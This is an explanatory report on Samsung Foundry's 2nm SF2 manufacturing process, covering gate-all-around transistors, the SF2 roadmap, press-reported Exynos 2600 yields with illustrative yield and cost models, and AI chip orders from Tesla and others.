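# Samsung Foundry's 2nm SF2 Process and Its AI Chip Customers

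## What is SF2, and how does it differ from Samsung's earlier processes?

SF2 is the first 2-nanometre-class manufacturing process from Samsung Foundry, the arm of Samsung Electronics that makes chips to other companies' designs. Foundries serve companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which design chips but have no factories to make them. Mass production on SF2 began in late 2025 with the Exynos 2600, a phone processor that Samsung designed itself.

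Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The number once roughly matched a real dimension of the transistor. Today "2nm" only marks the generation after 3nm and before 1.4nm, and each manufacturer decides when to move to a new number.

Only Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC still competed at this level in June 2024, according to Zafar's *Samsung Announces SF2Z Chip Manufacturing Techology, New Solution For AI Products*. Cost is a large part of the reason so few remain. Samsung's new campus in Taylor, Texas, with two factories, a packaging plant and a research centre, has a reported cost of about $44 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (2026). TSMC is the largest foundry, with roughly eleven times Samsung's foundry revenue. Its N2 process is SF2's direct rival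 and TSMC's first to use the type of transistor that Samsung adopted one node earlier.

### The gate-all-around transistor

A transistor is a switch. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. The voltage on a third terminal, the gate, controls whether the channel conducts.

The voltage on a transistor's drain creates an electric field that reaches into the channel. The gate's field dominates when the channel is long, but in a short channel the drain's field lowers the barrier that should hold the current back, so some current flows even when the transistor is off. A modern processor has billions of transistors, so this leakage wastes a good deal of power in idle circuits.

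From 2011, chipmakers dealt with the problem by using a fin-shaped transistor, or FinFET, in which the gate covers the top and both sides of an upright silicon fin. That worked for about a decade. But the base of the fin is joined to the silicon below, where the gate cannot reach, and the drain's field penetrates further each time the gate is shortened. Engineers can compensate by making the fins thinner, but eventually the fins become hard to make and carry too little current.

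A gate-all-around (GAA) transistor has gate material on all four sides of the channel. Manufacturers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cut the stack to shape, dissolve the silicon-germanium and fill the gaps with insulator and gate metal. The remaining silicon forms the channel as a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each surrounded by the gate. No part of the channel is more than a few nanometres from the gate, so the gate can shut off a shorter channel.

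Better control also allows a lower supply voltage. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance of the circuits, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. A 10% cut in voltage therefore reduces switching power by about 19% at the same speed.

Samsung calls its version the Multi-Bridge-Channel FET, or MBCFET. When it announced the first production in June 2022, Samsung (2022) stressed that it used wide, flat sheets instead of the narrow wires in other GAA designs, and that it could adjust the width of the sheets to suit the customer. Width matters because current flows near the surfaces that face the gate. For N sheets of width w and thickness t, the effective channel width is about 2N(w + t). Three sheets 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick (illustrative numbers, not Samsung's) give 210 nm, and halving the sheet width gives 120 nm. The wider transistor delivers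 more current and switches its load faster, but its gate needs more charge at every switch. A designer can therefore use wide sheets in the circuits that limit a chip's speed and narrow ones elsewhere. In a FinFET, a designer can change the effective width only by adding or removing whole fins.

Samsung gave transistor-level figures for SF2 ahead of a technical conference in June 2024. *Samsung Foundry Update* (Shilov, 2024) reports that the performance of narrow transistors rose 29% for the N-type and 46% for the P-type, the two complementary kinds of switch in logic circuits. Wide transistors gained 11% and 23%. Leakage across the whole product fell by about half and variation between transistors by 26% compared with FinFET technology. Samsung did not name the FinFET process it used as the baseline, so these numbers do not show how much SF2 improves on Samsung's 3nm GAA process.

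TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and examines them under microscopes, has studied SF2 independently. Its *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026) reports that the processor from a Galaxy S26+ phone contains stacks of nanosheet channels, as Samsung had described. A separate study, *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Transistor Characterization* (2026), covers electrical measurements of transistors from the chip's high-performance core. These include gate leakage, the voltage at which the transistors turn on, and how far the drain voltage shifts that point, which is a direct measure of the short-channel problem. The public summaries don't give the measured values, so they confirm the transistor's structure but not Samsung's performance claims.

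### From 3nm to 2nm

SF2 uses gate-all-around (GAA) transistors, which Samsung first put into production in June 2022 with its 3nm process, SF3E, ahead of every other foundry. Samsung claimed SF3E offered up to 45% lower power, 23% more performance and 16% less area than its 5nm process.

Few customers adopted Samsung's 3nm GAA process. The first 3nm GAA chip that TechInsights identified came from a bitcoin-mining machine made by the Chinese manufacturer MicroBT (*Samsung's Groundbreaking 3nm GAA Process*). Almost two years after production began, Shilov could find no publicly disclosed SF3E products except small cryptocurrency-mining chips. Foundries often start a new process with such chips because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. In the third year of production, TechInsights' *With upgraded SF3, is Samsung's High-Performance Computing (HPC) opportunity under-estimated?*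 described Samsung's foundry as struggling to win customers, especially for large, profitable data-centre chips.

The usual explanation for why Samsung's 3nm process attracted few customers is its low yield (yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work). Sohail wrote in *Samsung Progresses To 50% Yields On Its 2nm GAA Process* that 3nm yields never exceeded 30% and that this kept customers away. But Samsung told investors in July 2024 that the yield of its first 3nm process had reached maturity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics "3nm 1st Generation Process Yield Reaches Maturity Stage"*. "Maturity" doesn't specify a yield, and the 30% figure comes from press reporting, so neither is conclusive. The small number of 3nm products fits Sohail's account better.

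The improved 3nm process, SF3, also came late. Samsung had scheduled it for 2023 in its 2021 roadmap, but by June 2024 was planning production for the second half of that year. TechInsights then found SF3 in the Exynos W1000, a watch processor, and classed it as the second generation of GAA when comparing the two 3nm processes. The Exynos 2500 followed as Samsung's first phone processor with GAA transistors. SF2 kept to the 2025 production date that Samsung had promised in 2021. Samsung (2025) said in its third-quarter results that it would ramp up 2nm mass production in the final quarter of that year.

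Because of this history, sources disagree over whether SF2 is Samsung's second or third GAA generation. Shilov called it the second major GAA node, while the Korean outlet The Bell, summarised in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Achieves 30%+ Yield in SF2 Test Production* (2025), called it third-generation GAA. SF2 is second if one counts nodes (3nm and 2nm) and third if one counts processes (SF3E, SF3 and SF2). Samsung's own documents support both counts. In its June 2024 roadmap announcement, Samsung (2024) described SF3 as its second-generation 3nm process and SF2 as its first-generation 2nm node.

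Accounts of the origin of the name SF2 differ. In March 2024, Tsai and Wu (2024), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, relayed a Korean report that Samsung was renaming its second-generation 3nm process "2nm" and that partners had had to sign new contracts. That cannot be quite right if it refers to SF3, which Samsung went on to produce under its 3nm name. Three months later, a Samsung spokesperson told Shilov (2024), in *Samsung Foundry Unveils Updated Roadmap*, that SF2 was the new name for an improved form of SF3P, a planned high-performance member of the 3nm family. By Samsung's account, then, SF2 grew out of a 3nm process, with changes that the company considered large enough for a new number.

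### Samsung's stated gains

In June 2023, Samsung (2023) put the improvement of SF2 over SF3 at 12% in performance, 25% in power efficiency and 5% in area. *Samsung Updates Foundry Roadmap* (Shilov, 2023) specifies that the 25% applies at the same clock speed and the 12% at the same power, both for a design of the same complexity. A chip therefore does not normally get both gains in full, and a designer can use the improvement to make a cooler chip, a faster one, or something in between.

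SF2's 5% area reduction is small for a new node name, and lets a wafer hold only about 5% more dies. If the labels were real lengths, moving from 3nm to 2nm would shrink a circuit to (2/3)², or 44%, of its former area. For decades chipmakers aimed to halve the area with each full node. Samsung's earlier steps were also larger; SF3, for example, cut logic area by 21% against its 4nm predecessor. One would expect a modest shrink from a process with its roots in the 3nm family.

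Samsung has since lowered two of the three numbers. In November 2025, it reported gains over second-generation 3nm of 5% in performance, 8% in power efficiency and 5% in area, figures that TrendForce (2025) traced to Samsung's third-quarter report. The coverage gives no reason for the drop. The 2023 figures may have been targets, or SF3 may have improved in the meantime, narrowing the gap. The 2023 figures also predate Samsung's statement that SF2 was a reworked SF3P, so they may describe a somewhat different process. The later figures deserve more weight because Samsung published them after SF2 entered production, and they show only a small improvement over SF3.

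### The SF2 family

Samsung plans several versions under the 2nm label. It presented its current roadmap at the SAFE Forum, a meeting for its foundry partners, in San Jose in May 2026 and in Seoul on 1 July. *SamsungElectronics Hosts SAFE Forum… Unveils AI Foundry Technology Roadmap* (Kim, 2026) described the event as smaller than in earlier years and held behind closed doors. The dates below come from *Samsung could begin making its most advanced 2nm chips next year* (Shaik, 2026), except for SF2P. Samsung gave a newer date for that version on its 29 October earnings call, according to *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (Kwon, 2026).

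| Version | Main change or purpose | Latest date for mass production |
|---|---|---|
| SF2 | First 2nm process, used first for phones | Since late 2025 |
| SF2P | Faster transistors, lower power | Fourth quarter of 2026, for a phone chip |
| SF2P+ | Further gains over SF2P | 2027–28 |
| SF2X | AI and high-performance computing | 2028 |
| SF2A | Cars: reliability under heat and vibration | 2027 in the 2024 plan; absent in July 2026 |
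| SF2Z | Power wiring on the back of the wafer | 2027 in the 2024 plan; absent in July 2026 |

SF2P looks like the bigger advance, because its claimed gains over SF2 are well above what Samsung now claims for the step from SF3 to SF2. Shin Jong-shin, who heads design platform development at Samsung Foundry, told the Seoul forum that moving from SF2 to SF2P cuts power by 26% and raises operating frequency by 15%, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Expands 2nm Portfolio Ahead of 2029 SF1.4 Mass Production* (2026). Shin said more than half of the gain comes from design-technology co-optimisation, in which engineers adjust circuit layouts and manufacturing steps to suit each other rather than relying only on a better transistor.

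Sources disagree on how SF2P affects chip area. In 2024, Shilov described its transistors as faster but less dense, while TweakTown's *Samsung reportedly completes basic design of second-gen 2nm GAA process* later reported an 8% smaller area than SF2. Sohail wrote that Samsung had told the firms that help customers with chip design to promote SF2P instead of SF2.

SF2X, the version meant for AI accelerators, has been delayed. The 2024 roadmap scheduled it for production in 2026, but it now comes after SF2P+. Circuit blocks made for SF2P and SF2P+ will also work on SF2X, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics says 1.4-nanometer process is on track for mass production* (2026), so customers can start designing on an earlier process and reuse much of the work.

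SF2Z, which would introduce backside power delivery, would be the largest structural change. In SF2, power and signal wires compete for space in the layers above the transistors. Voltage also drops as current passes through the thin metal in those layers, and it drops more in large processors that draw heavy current. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other face of the wafer, which shortens their path and leaves the front to the signal wires. SF2Z's schedule is uncertain. Shaik noted that Samsung did not mention the process in July 2026 and that it might have been renamed, delayed or merged into SF2P+. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029* still listed both SF2Z and SF2A among the processes that Samsung was refining.

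Samsung has delayed its 1.4nm node from 2027 to 2029, so it will have to rely on these 2nm versions to compete for leading-edge orders for two years longer than it planned in 2024.

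## What do the Exynos 2600 and the reported yields show?

System LSI, Samsung's chip-design business, designed the Exynos 2600, the first SF2 product. Sohail's *Samsung Has Reportedly Kicked Off Mass Production Of Its Exynos 2600* cites a report by the Korean business outlet The Bell that mass production began in late September 2025, with the first finished wafers due about a month later. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics* reports that Samsung confirmed on its 30 October earnings call that production had started.

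The Exynos 2600 reached buyers in early 2026 in Galaxy S26 phones. SamMobile (2026) reported that Samsung's phone division chose it for the S26 and S26+ in most countries after reviewing its performance, but kept Qualcomm's Snapdragon processor for the S26 Ultra worldwide.

Earlier Exynos phone processors were monolithic, with all the main circuits on one die. TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 Brings 2nm to Smartphones* (2026) reports that Samsung had to abandon this layout to release the first 2nm phone chip. A non-monolithic design divides the circuits among two or more dies. Each die is then smaller and less likely to contain a defect, and designers can leave circuits that gain little from 2nm on an older, cheaper process. However, signals use more energy when they travel between dies, and packaging becomes more complicated.

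*Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) maps one die from the processor, labelled S5E9965. TechInsights' public summary doesn't list the circuits that Samsung moved or give yield as the reason. If the mapped die is smaller than a monolithic version would have been, its yield is also higher than that version's would have been on the same process.

### Samsung as its own first customer

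The S26 phones show that SF2 can produce a complex processor in commercial volume. They are weaker evidence that an outside company could depend on the process, because Samsung can tolerate problems that a customer would not.

When many Exynos 2600 dies on a wafer fail, Samsung bears the cost itself. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the foundry belongs to the same division as the memory business, whose record profits have absorbed the cost of low yields. Samsung could also fall back on Snapdragon if the Exynos 2600 ran late, as the previous model, the Exynos 2500, had. A company that designs an AI accelerator for a single foundry has no such substitute.

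An in-house product helps a foundry improve because engineers find the causes of defects by processing many wafers and tracing the failures. Han Jin-man, the head of Samsung Foundry, told shareholders that more experience with orders could raise yields, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung 2nm yields reportedly remain below mass production threshold*.

Phone chips are also an easier test than large data-centre processors. TechInsights (2026) noted that the first high-volume products on SF2, TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A process are all phones and laptops. SF2 has outside customers in Canaan and MicroBT, two Chinese makers of bitcoin-mining machines, but mining chips are small and repetitive, so they are weak evidence of how the process would handle a large AI chip.

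### What Samsung has said about yield

DIGITIMES noted that Samsung does not publish yield figures. *TSMC To Rule The 2nm Market With An Iron Fist* reports that a company contact told Sohail the same thing.

Samsung's results statements describe production only in general terms. In January 2026, three months after announcing the 2nm ramp-up, Samsung (2026) reported that the foundry had "commenced mass production of first-generation 2nm products". In its July results, Samsung (2026) looked ahead to "new mobile products based on the second-generation 2nm process".

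Samsung came closest to discussing 2nm yield on its January 2026 earnings call, when it said that development of its second-generation process, SF2P, was going smoothly, with "yield and performance targets being met", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics* (2026). It did not give the targets, and the statement did not cover SF2. In its January results release, Samsung also said that System LSI would expand sales through better chip performance and "stabilized yields", but gave no yield figure.

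### The yield reports

All the public figures therefore come from the press, which usually attributes them to unnamed people in the industry.

The earliest reported yields are from trial production. In February 2025, The Bell reported a yield of more than 30% in test production for the Exynos 2600, which was higher than expected, according to TrendForce. In April, the newspaper Asia Economy put the yield above 40%. That figure came from wafer tests at an outside company that handles later production steps, according to *Samsung's 2 nm GAA Node Process Test Yields Reportedly Pass 40% Mark* (T0@st, 2025). By June, Samsung had moved to prototype mass production and was aiming for more than 50%, according to a New Daily report cited in *Samsung’s 2nm Exynos 2600 Reportedly Enters Prototype Mass Production, Targets 50% Yield* (TrendForce, 2025).

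The Bell's yield figure had risen to 50% when it reported the start of mass production in September. Two very different figures followed in November: 37%, which SamMobile later cited without naming the original outlet, and an estimate of 55–60%, which TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Hits 55–60% 2nm Yields* (2025) attributes to Chosun Daily.

In January 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that internal and external evaluations both put the yield above 50%, and that Samsung had seen no critical defects in mass production of the Exynos 2600. In March, the business daily Hankyung put the yield at 60% for the mining chips and 50% for the Exynos 2600, according to SamMobile (2026). In April, the regional newspaper Busan Ilbo estimated a yield of about 55%. In June, The Korea Herald reported that the yield had passed 60% in the first quarter, according to North Korea Times' *Samsung foundry rebound gathers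 pace on AI chip wins*.

In July, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) mentioned a "market assumption" that the yield exceeded 60%. The supporting evidence was a Samsung engineer's post saying that a Tesla chip would use the 2nm process, which shows what a customer ordered but not how many dies work. In August, Tom's Hardware put the yield near 55%.

The newest figure is from 28 September 2026, when ChosunBiz reported a yield close to 60%. 鲍's article, *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*, says ChosunBiz's sources put the yield at about 30% in mid-2025, in the 50s in January 2026 and around 55% in August. It also says Samsung makes the Exynos 2600 at its Hwaseong site in South Korea.

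### Why the figures conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the chips. Another TechPowerUp editor commented under T0@st's article that a yield means little without the die size, since 40% would be good for a 600 mm² chip but poor for a 60 mm² one. Most reports give a single "2nm yield" without naming a chip, so Hankyung's separate figures are more informative. Some reports also mix up the versions of the process. SamMobile's March article, for example, introduces the numbers as results for SF2P, although the Exynos 2600 uses SF2.

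Reported yields also depend on the stage of testing, so two different figures could describe the same wafers. A factory first tests dies while they are still on the wafer. More dies fail later, during packaging or in binning, where the manufacturer sorts chips by speed and power use. According to DIGITIMES, Busan Ilbo's 55% could fall to about 40% after these steps.

Yield also depends on the speed and power targets that a die must meet. A die may work at a low clock speed but fail at the speed the phone needs. If Samsung relaxes either target, more dies pass even if the number of defects stays the same. New Daily specified that Samsung wanted its 50% yield without giving up performance, but the other reports rarely state a speed or power target.

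None of this fully explains the figures for 2025. DIGITIMES and SamMobile reported in spring 2026 that the yield had been only about 20% in the second half of 2025, but The Bell had reported 50% at the time. Either the earlier reports were too optimistic or the later ones measured something else. Samsung nearly tripled its yield in about a year if it started from 20%, but gained less than ten percentage points if it started from The Bell's 50%. Wccftech similarly noted that a later report of 50% meant no improvement since September 2025.

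Press figures for yields can remain uncertain even years later. For Samsung's 3nm process, Sohail put the yield at 30% at most, while ChosunBiz reported about 50% after three years of production.

The yields reported for 2026 vary less. Most are between 50% and just over 60%, and those from reports that name the Exynos 2600 are at the lower end. A wafer-test yield in the mid-to-high 50s is a reasonable estimate for a phone-sized die in autumn 2026, although it still relies on anonymous sources.

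### What a phone chip's yield implies for a large AI chip

A simple model shows why die size matters so much. Suppose that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die with area A then has an average of A·D defects, and the probability that it has none is

Y = exp(−A·D)

where Y is the yield. Take a die of 1 cm² with a yield of 55%, as an illustration rather than a measurement of the Exynos 2600. The defect density is then −ln(0.55), or about 0.6 per cm². A die of 4 cm² on the same process works only if all four of its square centimetres are free of defects. Its yield is 0.55 to the fourth power, or about 9%. If the smaller die had a yield of 70%, the defect density would be about 0.36 per cm² and the larger die would yield about 24%.

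The model is also useful for comparing reports. A yield of 40% implies about 0.15 defects per cm² on a 600 mm² die but 1.5 on a 60 mm² die. Hankyung's figures look less encouraging once die size is considered. With equal defect densities, yields of 60% for the mining chip and 50% for the Exynos 2600 would mean that the mining chip has about three quarters of the Exynos's area. If the mining chip is much smaller than that, its yield should be well above 60%. The reported 60% would then probably mean that something other than random defects is causing failures, or that the two figures use different tests.

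For large AI chips, the simple model is too pessimistic. Real defects tend to cluster, so some dies collect several while others escape. A common correction is

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, a process that yields 55% on the 1 cm² die would yield about 17% on the 4 cm² die, compared with 9% in the simple model.

Spare circuits make a bigger difference. An AI accelerator contains many copies of the same computing unit, and its designer can plan to sell it with a few of them switched off. Suppose these units fill 3.2 cm² of the 4 cm² die, the chip can tolerate two defects among them, and the remaining 0.8 cm² must be free of defects. With randomly scattered defects at 0.6 per cm², about 43% of the dies would be usable. At 0.36 per cm², 67% would be. The 9% figure is therefore not a forecast for any real AI chip on SF2. A forecast would require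 the chip's layout and Samsung's defect density, and neither is public.

### How yield affects cost

A foundry spends the same amount on processing a wafer however many of its dies work. The silicon cost of each good die is

C = W / (N·Y)

where W is the cost of the wafer, N the number of dies on it and Y the yield. The table applies this to a standard 300 mm wafer, which has room for about 640 dies of 1 cm² or 143 dies of 4 cm². The wafer cost of $20,000 is an assumption, and the yields come from the simple model without spare circuits.

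| Die area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.60 | 55% | 352 | $57 |
| 1 cm² | 0.36 | 70% | 448 | $45 |
| 4 cm² | 0.60 | 9% | 13 | $1,530 |
| 4 cm² | 0.36 | 24% | 34 | $580 |

The same process improvement cuts the cost of the small die by about a fifth and the cost of the large die by more than 60%. A gap in yield therefore matters more to designers of AI accelerators than to designers of phone chips.

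The customer pays for faulty dies if the foundry charges by the wafer, and the foundry pays if it charges by the working die. In either case, a foundry with a low yield has to accept less money per wafer to compete. In the example, a foundry at 55% yield would have to charge 21% less per wafer than a rival at 70% to match the rival's cost per working die for the small die. For the large die, the discount would have to be 62%, or about 35% with the spare circuits described above. Samsung has been offering flexible prices to attract 2nm customers, according to the Chosun Daily report that TrendForce relayed in November 2025. Discounts could plausibly make up for the yield gap on a phone chip, but they would be much harder to sustain on a large accelerator.

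This is why press reports treat 60–70% as the level at which outside orders become worthwhile. DIGITIMES gives about 60% as the usual minimum for reliable volume production. The Korea Herald reported that full mass-production economics require roughly 70%, though industry officials thought just above 60% was enough for initial output and talks with customers. Sohail also named 70% as the benchmark for winning over a company such as Qualcomm. These are rules of thumb, since the break-even point depends on the die, the price and how busy the factory is. A fuller factory spreads its fixed costs over more wafers. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that Samsung's foundry business could approach full use in the second half of 2026.

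Customers also need to know how many chips will arrive and when. If the yield drops from 60% to 50%, a customer receives a sixth fewer chips from the same number of wafers, and making replacements can take months because each wafer goes through so many steps. A customer may therefore prefer a stable yield to a slightly higher one that fluctuates.

Yield was still an obstacle to outside orders in late 2026. As of September, Samsung and Qualcomm had not settled pricing, yield or process optimisation in their 2nm talks, according to *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026). On 2 December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) treated yield as the deciding factor.

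Samsung will also have to reach a good yield again at its new factory in Taylor, Texas. The Exynos 2600 figures come from production in South Korea, and a new factory has different machines and staff, so its early yield can be lower even with the same process. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) argued that competitive yields and stable output at Taylor would determine whether Samsung could turn its large orders into a wider recovery.

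## Which AI chip designers have committed to SF2?

Samsung's firmest 2nm orders for AI chips come from Tesla and from Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Tesla's order is much larger, and its first chips are due in volume in 2027. The evidence for other customers is mostly press reports. Tesla and Preferred Networks have committed to Samsung's 2nm generation rather than specifically to SF2, its first version, since a chip that enters production in 2027 may well use a successor such as SF2P.

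| Designer | Chip | Evidence for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | AI6 | Samsung disclosed the contract; Elon Musk named the customer and the chip |
| Tesla | AI5 (Samsung's version) | Musk confirmed Samsung's role; a Samsung engineer announced the 2nm tape-out |
| Preferred Networks | Unnamed AI accelerator | Samsung announced the order in July 2024 |
| DeepX | DX-M2 | Press reports of a planned tape-out |
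| Anthropic | Custom inference chip | Press reports of a contract |
| Google | Input/output die of a future TPU | Press reports of talks |
| Amazon and Google | Server processors, not before 2028 | Press reports of talks |

### Tesla's contract

In July 2025, Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion chip contract in a regulatory filing that did not name the customer. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, then wrote on X that the customer was Tesla, whose AI6 chip Samsung would make in Taylor, Texas. The contract lasts until the end of 2033, according to *Samsung Electronics scores a major Tesla deal* (Nusca, 2025).

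Samsung already makes Tesla's current car processor, AI4, on a 7nm process. Tesla wants to use AI6 in its cars and also in its Optimus humanoid robots and Dojo, its supercomputer for training neural networks, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla AI6 chip on Samsung 2nm process may first go to Optimus*.

Musk called the $16.5 billion "just the bare minimum" and expected actual output to be several times higher, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tesla signs $16.5B chip manufacturing contract with Samsung* (2025). Electrek's *Tesla AI6 chip delayed ~6 months as Samsung 2nm production slips* reports that the initial volume is about 16,000 wafers a month and that Tesla has discussed raising it to about 40,000. At $20,000 per wafer, the price assumed in the cost example above, six years of production would cost roughly $23 billion at the initial volume and $58 billion, or three and a half times the contract's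 value, at the larger one. Musk's forecast therefore depends on the larger volume, which was still under discussion.

Musk wrote that Samsung had also agreed to let Tesla help improve manufacturing efficiency, an unusual role for a customer, and that he would walk the production line personally. Samsung has the order, but the factory still has to qualify. SiliconANGLE reported that Tesla wanted a yield of 60–70% and would evaluate the plant around the second half of 2027.

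### AI5 will come first

In July 2025, SiliconANGLE described TSMC as the manufacturer of AI5, AI6's predecessor, and expected mass production in 2026. By November, Tesla had added Samsung as a second manufacturer, and Musk said that high-volume production would be possible only in 2027, according to Tesla North's *Tesla AI5 Chip Coming in 2027, AI6 to Follow in 2028* (2025).

The two versions differ slightly because each foundry has its own design rules and library of basic circuits. Engineers have to redo the physical layout for each process, even when the chip is meant to run the same software. 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) reports that a Tesla presentation in November 2026 showed TSMC making AI5 on a 3nm-class process and Samsung making it on a 2nm-class one. Tesla now calls the chips SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap,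 adopts new 'SI' branding*. Most coverage keeps the older names.

AI5 is much more demanding than a phone processor. 快科技 reports that the chip is expected to draw 250 to 800 watts, depending on use, and will combine several dies in one package. Tesla expects it to deliver 40 times the performance of AI4. Musk attributes an eightfold gain to greater computing capacity and a fivefold gain to optimisation of the silicon.

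Musk announced in April 2026 that Tesla had taped out AI5 for both foundries. According to Nam, Samsung then had to fit the design to its own process. In July, James Kim, a principal engineer at Samsung Foundry, wrote on LinkedIn that the Samsung version had reached tape-out and that the Taylor fab would make it on "our latest 2nm" process. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the TSMC version had taped out several months earlier. James Kim deleted the post after news outlets reported on it, and Samsung declined to comment on its customers.

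Musk had posted a picture of an AI5 prototype marked "KR 2613", which Nam reads as made in Korea in the 13th week of 2026. That is more than three months before the reported 2nm tape-out. The marking may refer to packaging, or the prototype may have been an earlier version, so the picture is not good evidence that Samsung had already made AI5 on 2nm.

After tape-out, Samsung has to make the photomasks, process the first wafers and deliver engineering samples for Tesla to qualify. Musk told investors in July 2026 that high-volume production of AI5 would begin around the middle of 2027 (황, *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*, 2026). At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said he expected it around the second quarter of 2027 (凤凰网, *特斯拉2026年股东大会*, 2026; Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

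Samsung's own guidance is slightly later. On its October earnings call, it said that mass production of a new product for a large 2nm customer, which it did not name, would begin in the second half of 2027, according to Kwon. Tesla can start AI5 with TSMC's version, without Samsung, so if Samsung meant AI5, the second-quarter date probably refers to TSMC's version, with Samsung's following a few months later. Samsung could also have meant AI6 or another company's chip.

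### AI6 depends more heavily on Samsung

Tesla has assigned AI6 to Samsung alone. Mujtaba reports in *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* that Musk described the chip as having twice the performance of AI5 and a newer type of memory, LPDDR6. Tesla left some planned features out of AI5 to finish it sooner, and AI6 is meant to make up for those omissions.

AI6's schedule has already slipped. Electrek, citing the Korean trade publication The Elec, reports that Samsung postponed a 2nm multi-project wafer run planned for April by about six months, which pushed AI6's mass production towards late 2027. Customers on such a run share the cost of one set of masks to make test versions of their designs, so a postponement affects all of them. Electrek infers from the delay that the process still had problems with yield or maturity. That is plausible, but a foundry can also move a shared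 run because of scheduling or demand.

Musk said earlier in 2026 that Tesla might tape out AI6 in December, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push*, which cites Reuters. As of 5 December, there was no news that it had. 凤凰网's detailed account of the shareholder meeting two days earlier gives dates for AI5 and Tesla's planned chip factory but not for AI6.

Published estimates of AI6's timing range widely. Notebookcheck cites analysts who expected mass production in 2028 and peak output between 2029 and 2032, while 快科技 gives 2029–2030 for the chip's arrival. If Tesla meets its latest date for AI5, that chip will have taken 12 to 14 months to go from its April tape-out to volume production. The same interval after a December 2026 tape-out would put AI6 in volume production between December 2027 and February 2028. The Elec's late-2027 date is therefore possible but leaves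 no room for another delay. Electrek does not expect the chip in Tesla's cars or robots before 2028.

Tesla is not committing all its later chips to Samsung. Mujtaba reports that an improved version, AI6.5, will use TSMC's 2nm process in Arizona. Tesla and SpaceX are also planning Terafab, their own chip factory in Texas, with first test chips in June 2027 and volume production at the end of 2028 if all goes well, according to 凤凰网. These dates are ambitious for companies that have never run a leading-edge fab, but Samsung still cannot count on Tesla to keep increasing its orders until the contract ends in 2033. In July 2026, however, Karn Budhiraj, who runs Tesla's supply chain, said that future projects would make considerable use of Samsung's factory, according to 황.

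### The Taylor fab

The Tesla contract gave Samsung's Texas factory the large customer it had lacked. Samsung reportedly paused construction in 2024 because of weak demand. In December that year, the US government cut its subsidy for Samsung's Texas projects from up to $6.4 billion to up to $4.745 billion, after the company reduced its planned investment. By March 2025, the $17 billion factory was about 92% complete, but Samsung was not thought to have moved in any manufacturing equipment, according to SiliconANGLE.

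At the time of the contract, Samsung planned to set up production lines in the first half of 2026 and make small volumes from the second half of 2027. AI5 has increased the pressure to start sooner. In September 2026, Farooqui reported in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* that work on Tesla's chips had brought forward the start of production. This was most likely trial production, because Samsung said six weeks later that the first Taylor fab would begin operating in 2027, according to Kwon.

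It is unclear which version of the 2nm process Taylor will run. James Kim's phrase "latest 2nm" would fit SF2P, which was due to enter production in late 2026. 快科技 speculates that AI6 could use SF2P, the automotive version SF2A, or SF2Z, which has backside power wiring. SF2A would suit a car chip, but Samsung left both SF2A and SF2Z out of its July 2026 roadmap presentation, so SF2P looks more likely for AI5 and perhaps for AI6. If so, the largest order for Samsung's 2nm generation will not use SF2 itself, and the Exynos 2600's yield will be an even less direct guide to yields on that order.

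### Preferred Networks and DeepX

Preferred Networks was the first 2nm customer Samsung disclosed. In July 2024, Samsung announced that it would make an AI accelerator for the company on its 2nm process and package it with I-Cube S. This 2.5D packaging method places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a connecting layer of silicon. Gaonchips, a South Korean firm that prepares customers' designs for Samsung's processes, would do the design work.

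It is unclear what became of this chip. The announcement did not name a product, so the chip may not be among the MN-Core L processors that Preferred Networks now plans for 2027. Preferred Networks has also described the L series as having memory stacked on top of the processor, whereas I-Cube S places memory beside it.

Preferred Networks has since found another possible manufacturer in Rapidus, a Japanese foundry that is developing its own 2nm process. In January 2025, the two companies and the data-centre company Sakura Internet reached a basic agreement on Japanese-made AI infrastructure. This does not mean that Preferred Networks cancelled its Samsung order. But that order dates from 2024 and has no known product, so it is weaker evidence of continuing commitment than Tesla's, which has a tape-out and a production date.

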